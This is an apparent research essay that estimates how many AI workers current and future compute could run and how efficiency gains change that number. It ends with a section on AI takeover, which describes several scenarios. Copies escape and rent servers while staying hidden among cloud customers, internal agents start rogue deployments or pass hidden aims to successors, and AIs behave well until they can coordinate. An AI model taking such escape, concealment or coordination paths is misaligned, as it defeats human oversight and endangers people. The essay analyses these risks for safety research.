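Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it multiplied ChatGPT's estimated 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Its calculation uses a median of 19 trillion.

Dividing the number of tokens generated per day by the 240,000 a person might think in a workday gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the 0.8 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 used for a workday of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median of 7 million workers, or about 2.3 million working concurrently, with a range from 130,000 to 100 million.

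*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) follows Epoch AI's method but counts only AI researchers. It assumes that OpenAI can generate 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day and that a researcher's workday takes 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 to 200 million, or 0.7 to 67 million working at once. Frontier AI companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

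The 500,000 tokens are the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. A model can run for eight hours without accomplishing what a researcher would in a day, so matching a researcher's daily work may take more tokens. The figure also leaves out the roughly 29 million tokens the models read per run. Chan and colleagues note that the estimate assumes an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

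caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, started from prices instead. About $80 worth of tokens did 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 for each hour. That was about half the hourly cost of running an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so one H100 could run two workers. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million workers with every chip on inference. The result depends on the rental price. At about $8 an hour, closer to what Amazon charged for the H200 chips that ran GLM 5.2, it falls to 5.3 million.

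The 01.me post compared three estimates for early 2026:

- **Chips:** 6 million H200-equivalents, with 60% on inference and 15 digital employees for every eight chips, give 6.8 million.
- **Electricity:** 10 gigawatts at 650 watts each give 15.4 million.
- **Revenue:** $90 billion a year, at $691 to $1,440 a month for each employee, gives about 8 million.

The chip and revenue results seem to agree, but they use different units. The chip and electricity results count concurrent workers, while the revenue result counts full-time employees, because the monthly price covers 160 hours of work. Those 8 million employees equal only about 1.8 million concurrent workers.

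The chip estimate may be lower than the electricity estimate because it counts too few chips. Epoch AI's total for January 2026 was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Using that total would raise the chip estimate to between 13 and 17 million, even after allowing for the H200's faster memory. That is about the same as the electricity estimate.

A digital employee in the post writes 100 tokens a second, or 2.9 million in eight hours. The office agents at SemiAnalysis wrote about 50,000 tokens for a day's work, though they read far more. So one digital employee may do the work of many people, and the post's estimate of the advantage is 10 to 100 times for code and documents.

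Both 01.me and caseymilkweed compare their totals with a billion human knowledge workers and get about 1%. In full-time equivalents, the AI share would be about 3%.

### The estimates in one unit

The table converts each estimate to concurrent workers, and the last column shows the number of workers per chip. Where an estimate gives only FLOP/s, we assume that an H100 delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP/s, or 40% of its 16-bit peak.

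| Estimate | Computers counted | Published figure | Concurrent workers | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, median brain | The world's computers, 2016 | Hundreds to about a thousand | 200 to 1,500 | 0.0004 |
| Grace, smallest brain | The world's computers, 2016 | Under 100 million | 7 to 50 million | 13 |
| Sharma | Data centres, 2024 | 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup> | 18,000 to 11 million | 0.004 to 0.4 |
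| Davidson | GPT-4's training chips | 300,000 | 225,000 | 30 |
| Aschenbrenner | One future developer | 100 million | 100 million | Not given |
| Amodei | One developer, about 2027 | Millions at 10 to 100 times human speed | 10 million to several hundred million | Not given |
| 2024 calculation, rising cost | One developer, 2030 | 7,800 to 90,000 | 7,800 to 90,000 | 0.0001 to 0.002 |
| 2024 calculation, brain | One developer, 2030 | 22 million | 22 million | 0.4 |
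| 2024 calculation, chips | One developer, 2030 | 20 to 225 million | 20 to 225 million | 0.2 to 2 |
| 2024 calculation, flat cost | One developer, 2030 | 6.1 billion | 6.1 billion | 110 |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one developer's chips, late 2027 | 1 million at 50 times human speed | 19 to 50 million | 19 to 50 |
| caseymilkweed | The world's Nvidia chips, end of 2024 | 8 million | 8 million | 2 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips, late 2025 | 7 million | 2.3 million | 5 |
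| 01.me, chips | The world's inference chips, early 2026 | 6.8 million | 6.8 million | 2 |
| 01.me, electricity | 10 GW for inference, early 2026 | 15.4 million | 15.4 million | 2 |
| 01.me, revenue | AI sales, early 2026 | 8 million | 1.8 million | Not given |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's inference chips | 2 to 200 million | 0.7 to 67 million | 1.4 to 140 |
| Power calculation, 2.5 kW | The world's inference chips, December 2026 | | 7 to 10 million | 0.6 |
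| Power calculation, 100 W | The world's inference chips, December 2026 | | 170 to 250 million | 14 |

The estimates differ mostly in how much computation one worker needs. The number of workers per chip varies about a millionfold across the table. The number of chips varies too, but mostly because the estimates are for different years.

The estimates based on current models agree much more closely, with central values from about 2 to 14 workers per chip. They agree partly because their methods overlap. Chan and colleagues build on Epoch AI's work, and both use tokens as the measure.

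Those rates give roughly 20 to 250 million workers if a third to half of today's chips do inference, as is probably the case. Epoch AI's central rate gives 57 to 85 million. That seems a reasonable middle figure for tasks that models do well, though it doesn't include the people or extra AI needed to check the work.

### One developer's chips or the world's

Most of the estimates for future AI count only the chips of the company that builds it. Critics of the 2024 calculation argue that the first human-level AI could soon run on most of the world's AI chips.

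Counting the world's AI compute instead of OpenAI's alone raises the estimate about ninefold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power, according to Epoch AI, while the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI used 44% of its power for inference, it could run 8.4 million AI workers at 100 watts each, or about 330,000 at 2.5 kilowatts each. If it used all its power for inference, it could run 19 million or 760,000.

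The case for counting one developer is that it couldn't easily get more chips. Its rivals would want them too, and a government might forbid it from running such a valuable model on hardware it didn't control. The critics give four ways in which the AI could spread anyway:

- The AI could escape human control and copy itself to other computers.
- Someone could steal or leak the model's weights.
- Other developers could build an equally capable model.
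- The developer could rent more chips with the money its AI workers earned.

The argument about renting is the most interesting because it doesn't assume a theft or an accident. An AI that can do any remote job earns more per chip than almost anything else a cloud company's customers run, so its developer can outbid the other customers for chips. If two developers have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the chips will run human-level AI whichever developer wins.

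Defenders of the one-developer count reply that much of the world's computing is under long-term contract and that employers would take time to hire AI workers, so the extra income would arrive gradually. They also think an AI that is only just human-level is less likely to escape than a much smarter one, and that only a few companies are close enough to the frontier to catch up quickly.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already use mostly rented chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's AI computing tripled, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing would take about five years to grow from a ninth to half. An AI that could do any remote job might speed this up a lot, but somebody would still have to cancel contracts and move other customers off the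 machines.

For the first few months after a company builds such an AI, that company's chips are probably the right measure of how many copies could run. After a year or two, or immediately after a leak, the world's chips are a better guide. Home computers would add less than one might expect from their number, because a model with 100 billion parameters fills about 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, roughly twice the memory of an RTX 4090 graphics card.

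### What a count of workers can hide

The number of human workers an AI population could match depends on the job. 01.me's 6.8 million digital employees might match 68 to 680 million people on code and documents. When they have to click through ordinary desktop software, they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and each digital employee may be slower than a person.

A larger population can also be less capable. Based on Zeinali and colleagues' results, a data centre that switched from GLM 5.2 to Gemma 4 31B would count as having almost three times as many workers. But Gemma saved only about two-thirds as much time per task as GLM, and the tasks it failed would still need doing.

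Measuring the dollar value of the work instead of the hours saved can change which jobs look like the best use of electricity. For the same energy, GLM 5.2 saved 23% more time on factory supervision than on protective services, such as writing up retail investigations. But the factory work was worth about 20% less after subtracting the cost of running the AI.

The amount of research is especially hard to measure by counting workers. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work and some problems have to be solved in order. They also suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Twenty million AI researchers could therefore produce much less than 20 million times what one produces.

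The developer can also choose the population's size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that extra computing power can run more AI researchers, run fewer but smarter ones, or give each one more time to reason. If a developer doubles each copy's reasoning time, its chips can run only half as many copies, though the work may improve.

For questions about the moral status of AI, the number of individuals may matter more than the amount of work they do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems that seem like individuals because they have traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. Shiller estimates there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He expects most of them to be companions, personal assistants and game characters.

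Shiller counts each relationship with a user separately, so one model on one group of chips might supply a hundred virtual friends. If 300 million people each talked to an AI companion for half an hour a day, spread evenly around the clock, about 6 million companions would be running at any moment. Shiller would still count 300 million minds. Running several conversations on each chip at once would reduce the number of chips needed.

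## How gains in efficiency change the count

For tasks that models can already do, the number of AI workers that one gigawatt can run probably grows two- to fourfold a year. For the hardest work that the newest models can do, it may hardly be growing, because those models use more computation than the ones they replace. The yearly growth of the AI population depends on three multipliers:

growth in population = growth in power × growth in operations per joule ÷ growth in operations per hour of work

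An hour of work here means what a skilled person does in an hour, to the same standard every year. Suppose the power for AI doubles in a year, chips do 1.3 times as many operations per joule, and better software halves the number of operations needed for an hour of work. The number of copies that can run then grows 2 × 1.3 ÷ 0.5 = 5.2-fold. The doubling of power is realistic because the power capacity of AI sites has roughly doubled in the past year, but the other two multipliers are harder to estimate.

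### More operations per joule

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) tracks the rated power of data centre chips relative to their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. *Measured from the feed* (2026) lists the H100's rated power as 700 watts and its peak 16-bit speed as 989 trillion operations a second.

| Nvidia chip | Year | Joules per trillion operations (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 |
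| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.71 |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 |

In the fitted trend, energy per operation fell 31% a year, so operations per joule grew 1.45-fold a year. Efficiency rose elevenfold from 2016 to 2020 but only 2.9-fold from 2020 to 2024. The earlier gain was larger partly because the P100 lacked the matrix-multiplication circuits that later chips have. The later pace is about 1.3-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that chips do 26% to 40% more computing per watt each year.

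Chips also save energy by using fewer bits per number. At each chip's lowest precision, the energy per operation fell by 42% a year. The GB300 needs 0.1 joules per trillion operations with 4-bit numbers, less than a quarter of what the B200 needs with 16-bit ones. But this source of savings is running out. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the number of bits twice, and two more halvings would leave a single bit, which is probably too coarse for most models.

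Tests with running models show similar gains from newer chips. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared the B200 with the H100 at equal response speeds. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35%, or about 1.5 times as much work per joule. Zeinali and colleagues found a similar 1.6-fold gain. But one large model used 33% less energy on eight H100s than on two B200s, probably because the H100s had room to serve three times as many requests at once.

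Better memory can save energy even when the arithmetic stays the same. The H200 has the same rated power as the H100, but it fetches data 1.4 times as fast and can serve 44 long requests at once instead of 22. *The 1/W Law* (2026) projects that, running a 70-billion-parameter model, the H200 produces 2.1 times as many tokens per joule as the H100, and the B200 produces 2.8 times as many. Storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly doubles the H100's tokens per joule. The B200 projection is well above the gains in the tests, though the tests used different models.

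Chips designed only for inference could help further, but forecasters have expected only a small gain from them. AI 2027 forecast that they would raise the average chip's computing per unit of area to 2.4 times the H100's in 2027, compared with 2.2 times without them. It also forecast that a facility would need 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026, down from 1,300 in 2023. The estimate for the chips in place in December 2026 is about 1,400 watts, twice the forecast. Part of the gap is because the estimate includes older chips, and part may be because it overstates the power used by cooling and other equipment.

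### Fewer operations per hour of work

Developers keep getting the same results from smaller models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. By September 2024, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 64% on a general knowledge test, compared with 44% for GPT-3, according to data from Epoch AI. Operations per token therefore fell 58-fold in a little over four years, or about 2.6-fold a year. One common method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI has found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the most capable models within about a year.

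Distillation may work less well for agents than for exam questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below some size probably can't be good general agents however they are trained.

Sparse models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) identified the cheapest open models at each score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Sparse models were usually cheapest at the higher scores, while ordinary models were cheapest at the lowest scores and seemed to level off at about 60% correct. The sparse models also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain some of their lead.

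Models can also learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

Caching already removes most of the computation needed to reread text, so further savings will have to come from shrinking the stored results so that the chip has less data to fetch.

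### Why falling prices are a poor guide to energy

The best-known figures for AI efficiency are prices. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI took six benchmarks and found the cheapest model at each date that matched a given score. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, so they may not last.

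These figures leave out reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per question because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI now also gives that range as a very rough figure and says that its earlier estimate "isn't ideal evidence".

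Even the newer figures are a poor guide to energy use. Estimates for GLM 5.2 and for commercial tokens put electricity at between 0.4% and 12% of the cost of running a model, so a price can fall tenfold while energy use stays the same. In Zeinali and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS 120B cost about 3% more per task than GLM 5.2 but used 68% less energy. Litowitz and colleagues list six causes of falling prices and say that two of them, competition and better training techniques, save no energy. That seems right for competition, but better training saves energy when it lets a smaller model do the same job.

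Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the technical part. Anyone can host an open model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. They took the price trend for open models, divided it by the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining threefold yearly gain to software. They say this is similar to the result of an experiment by Saad-Falcon et al., which found a 3.1-fold energy saving from better models between 2023 and 2025. But over two years, that is only about 1.8-fold a year.

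Two other estimates are also modest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines one estimate for inference with three for training and estimates that software improves efficiency about 2.5-fold a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Those prices fall more slowly partly because each new model in a tier is better than the last.

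| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of a fixed capability | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Software alone, from open models' prices | 3-fold |
| Tadepalli | Software alone, four estimates pooled | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |
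| Saad-Falcon et al. | Software alone, from measured energy | 1.8-fold |
| Du | List prices within a tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

It seems reasonable to assume that better software increases the work done per joule 1.8- to 3-fold a year. Better chips add a further 1.3-fold gain, for a combined increase of 2.3- to 3.9-fold a year. The IEA writes that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, which is more than these figures support.

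### Whether frontier work is getting cheaper

All of those gains are for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the newest models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per run.

Continued growth in model size could cancel most of the software gain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a model's size grows with the square root of its training computation, a common rule of thumb, the operations per token would rise about 2.2-fold a year. Total size is a weaker guide to computation per token in sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

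The length of task that frontier models can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR figures that Tadepalli uses. Longer tasks take more tokens, but power per worker rises only if token use grows faster than the amount of work done. An agent that spends 16 times as many tokens on a task 16 times as long is no less efficient. The IEA says that reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text queries, but some of those tasks replace hours of human work instead of a minute.

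Nobody seems to have measured whether the energy per completed hour of frontier-level work has fallen. A proper test would run each year's best models on professional tasks, measure the electricity they used and check which tasks succeeded. Zeinali and colleagues took these measurements for five open models, but only at a single point in time. Commercial developers don't publish energy figures for their agents.

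Token prices are weak evidence of how the energy needed for an hour of frontier work has changed. GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for each hour of software work in 2025, and Opus 4.7 cost roughly $1 to $4 for each hour of office work in 2026. The jobs were different, so the cost could have fallen or stayed the same. The rising cost of benchmark runs suggests that it rose. A fair guess is that the energy for an hour of frontier work has stayed roughly flat. If so, the number of copies that can do each year's hardest feasible work grows only as fast as the power supply, about twofold a year, while the number that could do last year's work grows five- to eightfold.

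Cheaper AI also increases total use. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's more efficient steam engine had raised England's coal consumption by making coal worth using in new industries. Litowitz and colleagues expect efficiency to raise token use in the same way. Users may use the savings for longer reasoning or trivial tasks instead of more workers, though the extra demand doesn't reduce how many workers a gigawatt can run.

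### Three years at fixed power

The table shows how efficiency gains alone change the number of AI workers that 10 gigawatts of inference power can run over three years. At the start, that power runs 100 million workers at 100 watts each, or 4 million at 2.5 kilowatts each.

| Efficiency doubles every | Gain after three years | Workers, starting at 100 W | Workers, starting at 2.5 kW | Final power per worker |
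|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 256-fold | 26 billion | 1 billion | 0.4 W or 10 W |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 800 million | 32 million | 12.5 W or 313 W |
| 2 years | 2.8-fold | 283 million | 11 million | 35 W or 884 W |

The two-year doubling is about what better chips would give with no software progress. A one-year doubling is slightly slower than the recent rate for fixed tasks. The 4.5-month figure is an estimate of how quickly software reduces the computation needed to train a model, not to run one. Sustaining that rate for three years would also cut the power per worker to as little as a fiftieth of what a brain uses, so it is probably too fast unless AI greatly speeds up research.

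A software improvement can reach every existing chip within weeks, while a more efficient chip helps only after operators buy and install it.

### When AI workers improve AI

AI workers could do the research that makes AI more efficient. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, who could improve efficiency further. Chan and colleagues describe this loop with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

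dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

- **A** is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it does per operation, and dA/dt is how fast A improves.
- **E** is the amount of research labour.
- **λ** measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace.
- **β** measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency (A) doubles the number of researchers, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down.

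Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two intervals include values at which progress would fade.

The central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If A measures inference efficiency, the same chips could then run 512 times as many workers.

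A value of λ above 1 is surprising because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1. The conclusion still holds if λ is set to 1 and r stays the same, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

#### A second condition

Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency gains, which act like population growth by providing more AI researchers, from capability gains, which let AI do a larger share of the research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

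Tadepalli calculates r for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at frontier companies. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and staff by 0.86, which gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, r is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so better data on efficiency would help most to settle the question.

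#### What could stop the loop

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for AI workers. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion driven by software looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. How well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments is still an open question. They can do so in some cases, but small tests don't always show what works at the frontier.

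Past estimates of r may also be too high for a world with fixed computing power. Computing power grew quickly during the years they cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher.

Training time could also slow the loop. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, but in the 17-month calculation the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Developers would have to find most of the later gains without long training runs, perhaps by repeatedly improving one model. Economists have tested equations like this one only on growth of a few percent a year. Taken literally, the equation predicts infinite progress in a finite time, so it has to fail at some point.

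The loop seems plausible but far from certain. Progress may be more likely to speed up a lot and then slow down, as experiments and training time start to limit it, than to accelerate steadily for 17 months.

### Physical limits

If efficiency doubled every year, an AI worker that now uses 100 watts would match the brain's 20 watts in a little over two years, and one that uses 2.5 kilowatts would take about seven. At 20 watts per worker, the existing 50 gigawatts of AI capacity could run 2.5 billion workers if every chip were used for inference.

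A machine could use less power than the brain if it needed fewer operations for the same job. Chips are fairly close to the brain in energy per operation, if Carlsmith's rough estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is right. At that rate, the brain uses 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> joules per operation, compared with 10<sup>-13</sup> for a GB300 at its peak rate. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 10<sup>-15</sup> to 10<sup>-13</sup> joules per operation for new kinds of hardware, such as analog chips. The GB300 already reaches the upper end of that range, but only with 4-bit numbers and when no time is lost waiting for memory.

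Landauer's principle gives a much lower limit of k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 joules per bit erased, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. Litowitz and colleagues count 12 bits per token, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10<sup>-20</sup> joules per token. Their middle estimate for a token today is 1.8 joules, about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times that minimum.

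That ratio probably exaggerates the room for improvement. It counts only the bits in the finished token, while a model may do around a trillion operations to choose that token, and nobody knows how few operations would be enough. It is better to compare the minimum with the energy used by a single step in a chip's circuits, which is roughly a thousand to a million times higher, according to Litowitz and colleagues. If chips became 1.3 times as efficient each year, a thousandfold improvement would take about 26 years. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so a computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle use even less energy, but nobody has built one that can run a large model.

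## What the numbers mean for an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems, or a few people who command them, would gain and keep control over everyone else. The number of AI workers matters a lot if the AIs gain control by doing most of the world's work, but much less if they act from inside the company that built them. In that case a few thousand might be enough, and today's chips can run far more than that.

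### Karnofsky's argument

Many arguments about takeover assume an AI far more intelligent than any person. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AIs could win through numbers without being smarter than people. His argument has five steps:

1. A developer trains an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.
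2. Training takes so much more computation than running that the same computing power could run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their number may reach billions.
4. The copies cooperate to overpower humanity.
5. A group with human skills and a population close to humanity's could succeed.

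Step 4 is an assumption. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AIs want this "for some weird reason" and leaves the reasons to other essays. So the argument is about whether AIs could win if they tried together, not how likely they are to try.

The central number is 317 million copies, each running for a year. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and that running a copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The training computation could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or 317 million years. Both inputs draw on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, that used the brain and other "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. Karnofsky picked values that fit AI arriving around 2036. A later date would imply a bigger training run and more copies.

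By his comparison, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age people. The share would be larger in hours worked, since copies that run all year would equal about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

### The count with current inputs

The compute used for a current training run would support far fewer copies. According to Ostrovsky's guide, recent frontier runs take around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

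| Computation available | FLOP/s per worker | Workers for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>14</sup> | 317 million |
| A recent training run, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>14</sup> | 32,000 |
| A recent training run, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>13</sup> | 317,000 |
| OpenAI's inference chips for a year, 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 million |
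| All the world's AI chips for a year, 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>13</sup> | 700 million |

The rate of 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s is the earlier estimate for office tasks with a model of 100 billion active parameters. The last two rows assume 480,000 and 35 million H100-equivalents at 10% utilisation. If a training run lasts three months, the chips used for it could run about four times as many workers at once as the table shows, though chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one.

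An estimate of how many copies a developer could run is now much too low if it is based only on training computation. OpenAI's inference chips do about 30 times as much computation in a year as a recent training run takes.

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies is close to what all the world's AI chips could run today. A single developer would need roughly all of those chips to do the training run he describes. Even with every AI chip in the world, the run's 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would take four and a half years at 10% utilisation, or a little over one year at 40%. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size in nearly six years.

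His proportions are more reliable than his inputs. In the middle estimate, the world's inference chips could run 57 to 85 million AI workers, or 250 to 370 million full-time equivalents, which is 5% to 7% of the world's working-age people. But the estimate combines every developer's chips and includes only tasks that models can already do.

Planning a takeover is presumably much harder than office work. Epoch AI's *GATE* model implies that the hardest tasks in the economy take about 3,000 times as much computation as office work. If that guess is right, the same chips could run only 20,000 to 30,000 workers on such tasks. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require every copy to be a strategist, though, since a large number of ordinary workers with a few good planners might be enough.

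### How many workers each kind of takeover needs

#### AIs inside the company that built them

AI companies already rely on AI for much of their own research. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development they did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

AIs in this position already have chips, electricity and access to the company's systems, so they don't need money or a way to escape. Chan and colleagues warn that such AIs could "poison" the development of their successors, which might mean passing on the same hidden aims.

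The size of a company's research staff is a reasonable guide to how many AI workers a takeover would need. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Five thousand AI workers at 2.5 kilowatts each would use 12.5 megawatts, less than 1% of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A handful of copies might be enough if they had the right access.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them robust against serious efforts to stop them.

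The companies had some influence over what METR published. Any of them could have left the project without the public knowing, and METR admits that it withheld some unflattering claims that were weakly supported or not very relevant. The finding is also from early 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

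#### Copies that escape

A copy that escaped to outside computers would have to find its own chips and power. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H100s. A model of 5 terabytes would need about eight such servers. Either is a tiny amount of hardware for the cloud industry.

A few thousand escaped workers would also be affordable. Running GLM 5.2 cost $1.17 per hour of expert work saved, so 1,000 such workers would cost about $10 million a year. AIs that could find paid remote work might easily cover that, because a software engineer earns $50 to $100 an hour. A million workers would cost $10 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's revenue in January 2026.

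An AI population gets harder to hide as it grows. A thousand workers need between 100 kilowatts and 2.5 megawatts, which could go unnoticed among a cloud company's customers. A hundred million workers at 100 watts each would draw 10 gigawatts, all of which would become heat that has to leave the site. Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs could keep a huge population in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, therefore seems doubtful with today's hardware.

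Governments could try to cut off an escaped AI's supply of chips. Stopping it from earning or stealing money would be hard, and stopping it from renting computers may be easier. But checks on renters would have to cover everyone who rents even a single eight-chip server, including people who rent one on the AI's behalf.

Karnofsky also thinks a cautious world that runs very few human-level AIs would still be in danger, because ordinary computers would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could make a few copies, recruit some human allies and use its earnings to rent more machines. To outsiders, this might look like a small trading firm renting servers.

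An escaped group might not need to grow that large to do terrible harm. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses spread by themselves, whereas someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person. Attackers who used a virus could therefore be far fewer than the defenders.

#### AIs throughout the economy

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous, because it is profitable. Companies would give them more and more jobs, including running factories and perhaps military drones. AIs with hostile aims would mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grew, then act together when they had a real chance of winning.

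The AI population has to be large here because the AIs' power comes from how much of the work they do. The world has about a billion knowledge workers. Matching their hours would take about 230 million AI workers running continuously, which would draw 23 gigawatts at 100 watts each or 570 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. At the middle estimate, today's inference chips could supply a quarter to a third of those hours if the models were good enough.

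In the most extreme version, AI also does the physical work. Cotra describes a stage where every country relies on a fully automated military, and says that taking over the world would then be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted to. This seems right if the systems can act together, but the conclusion is mostly built into the premise, since people would by then have handed over the means of stopping them.

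People could also lose control without any attack. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily giving AIs more and more power until the AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources. This could happen even if every AI did what its user wanted, because each user would have a reason to hand over a little more. The number of AI workers therefore matters more in this scenario than their loyalty.

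#### A few people with a large AI workforce

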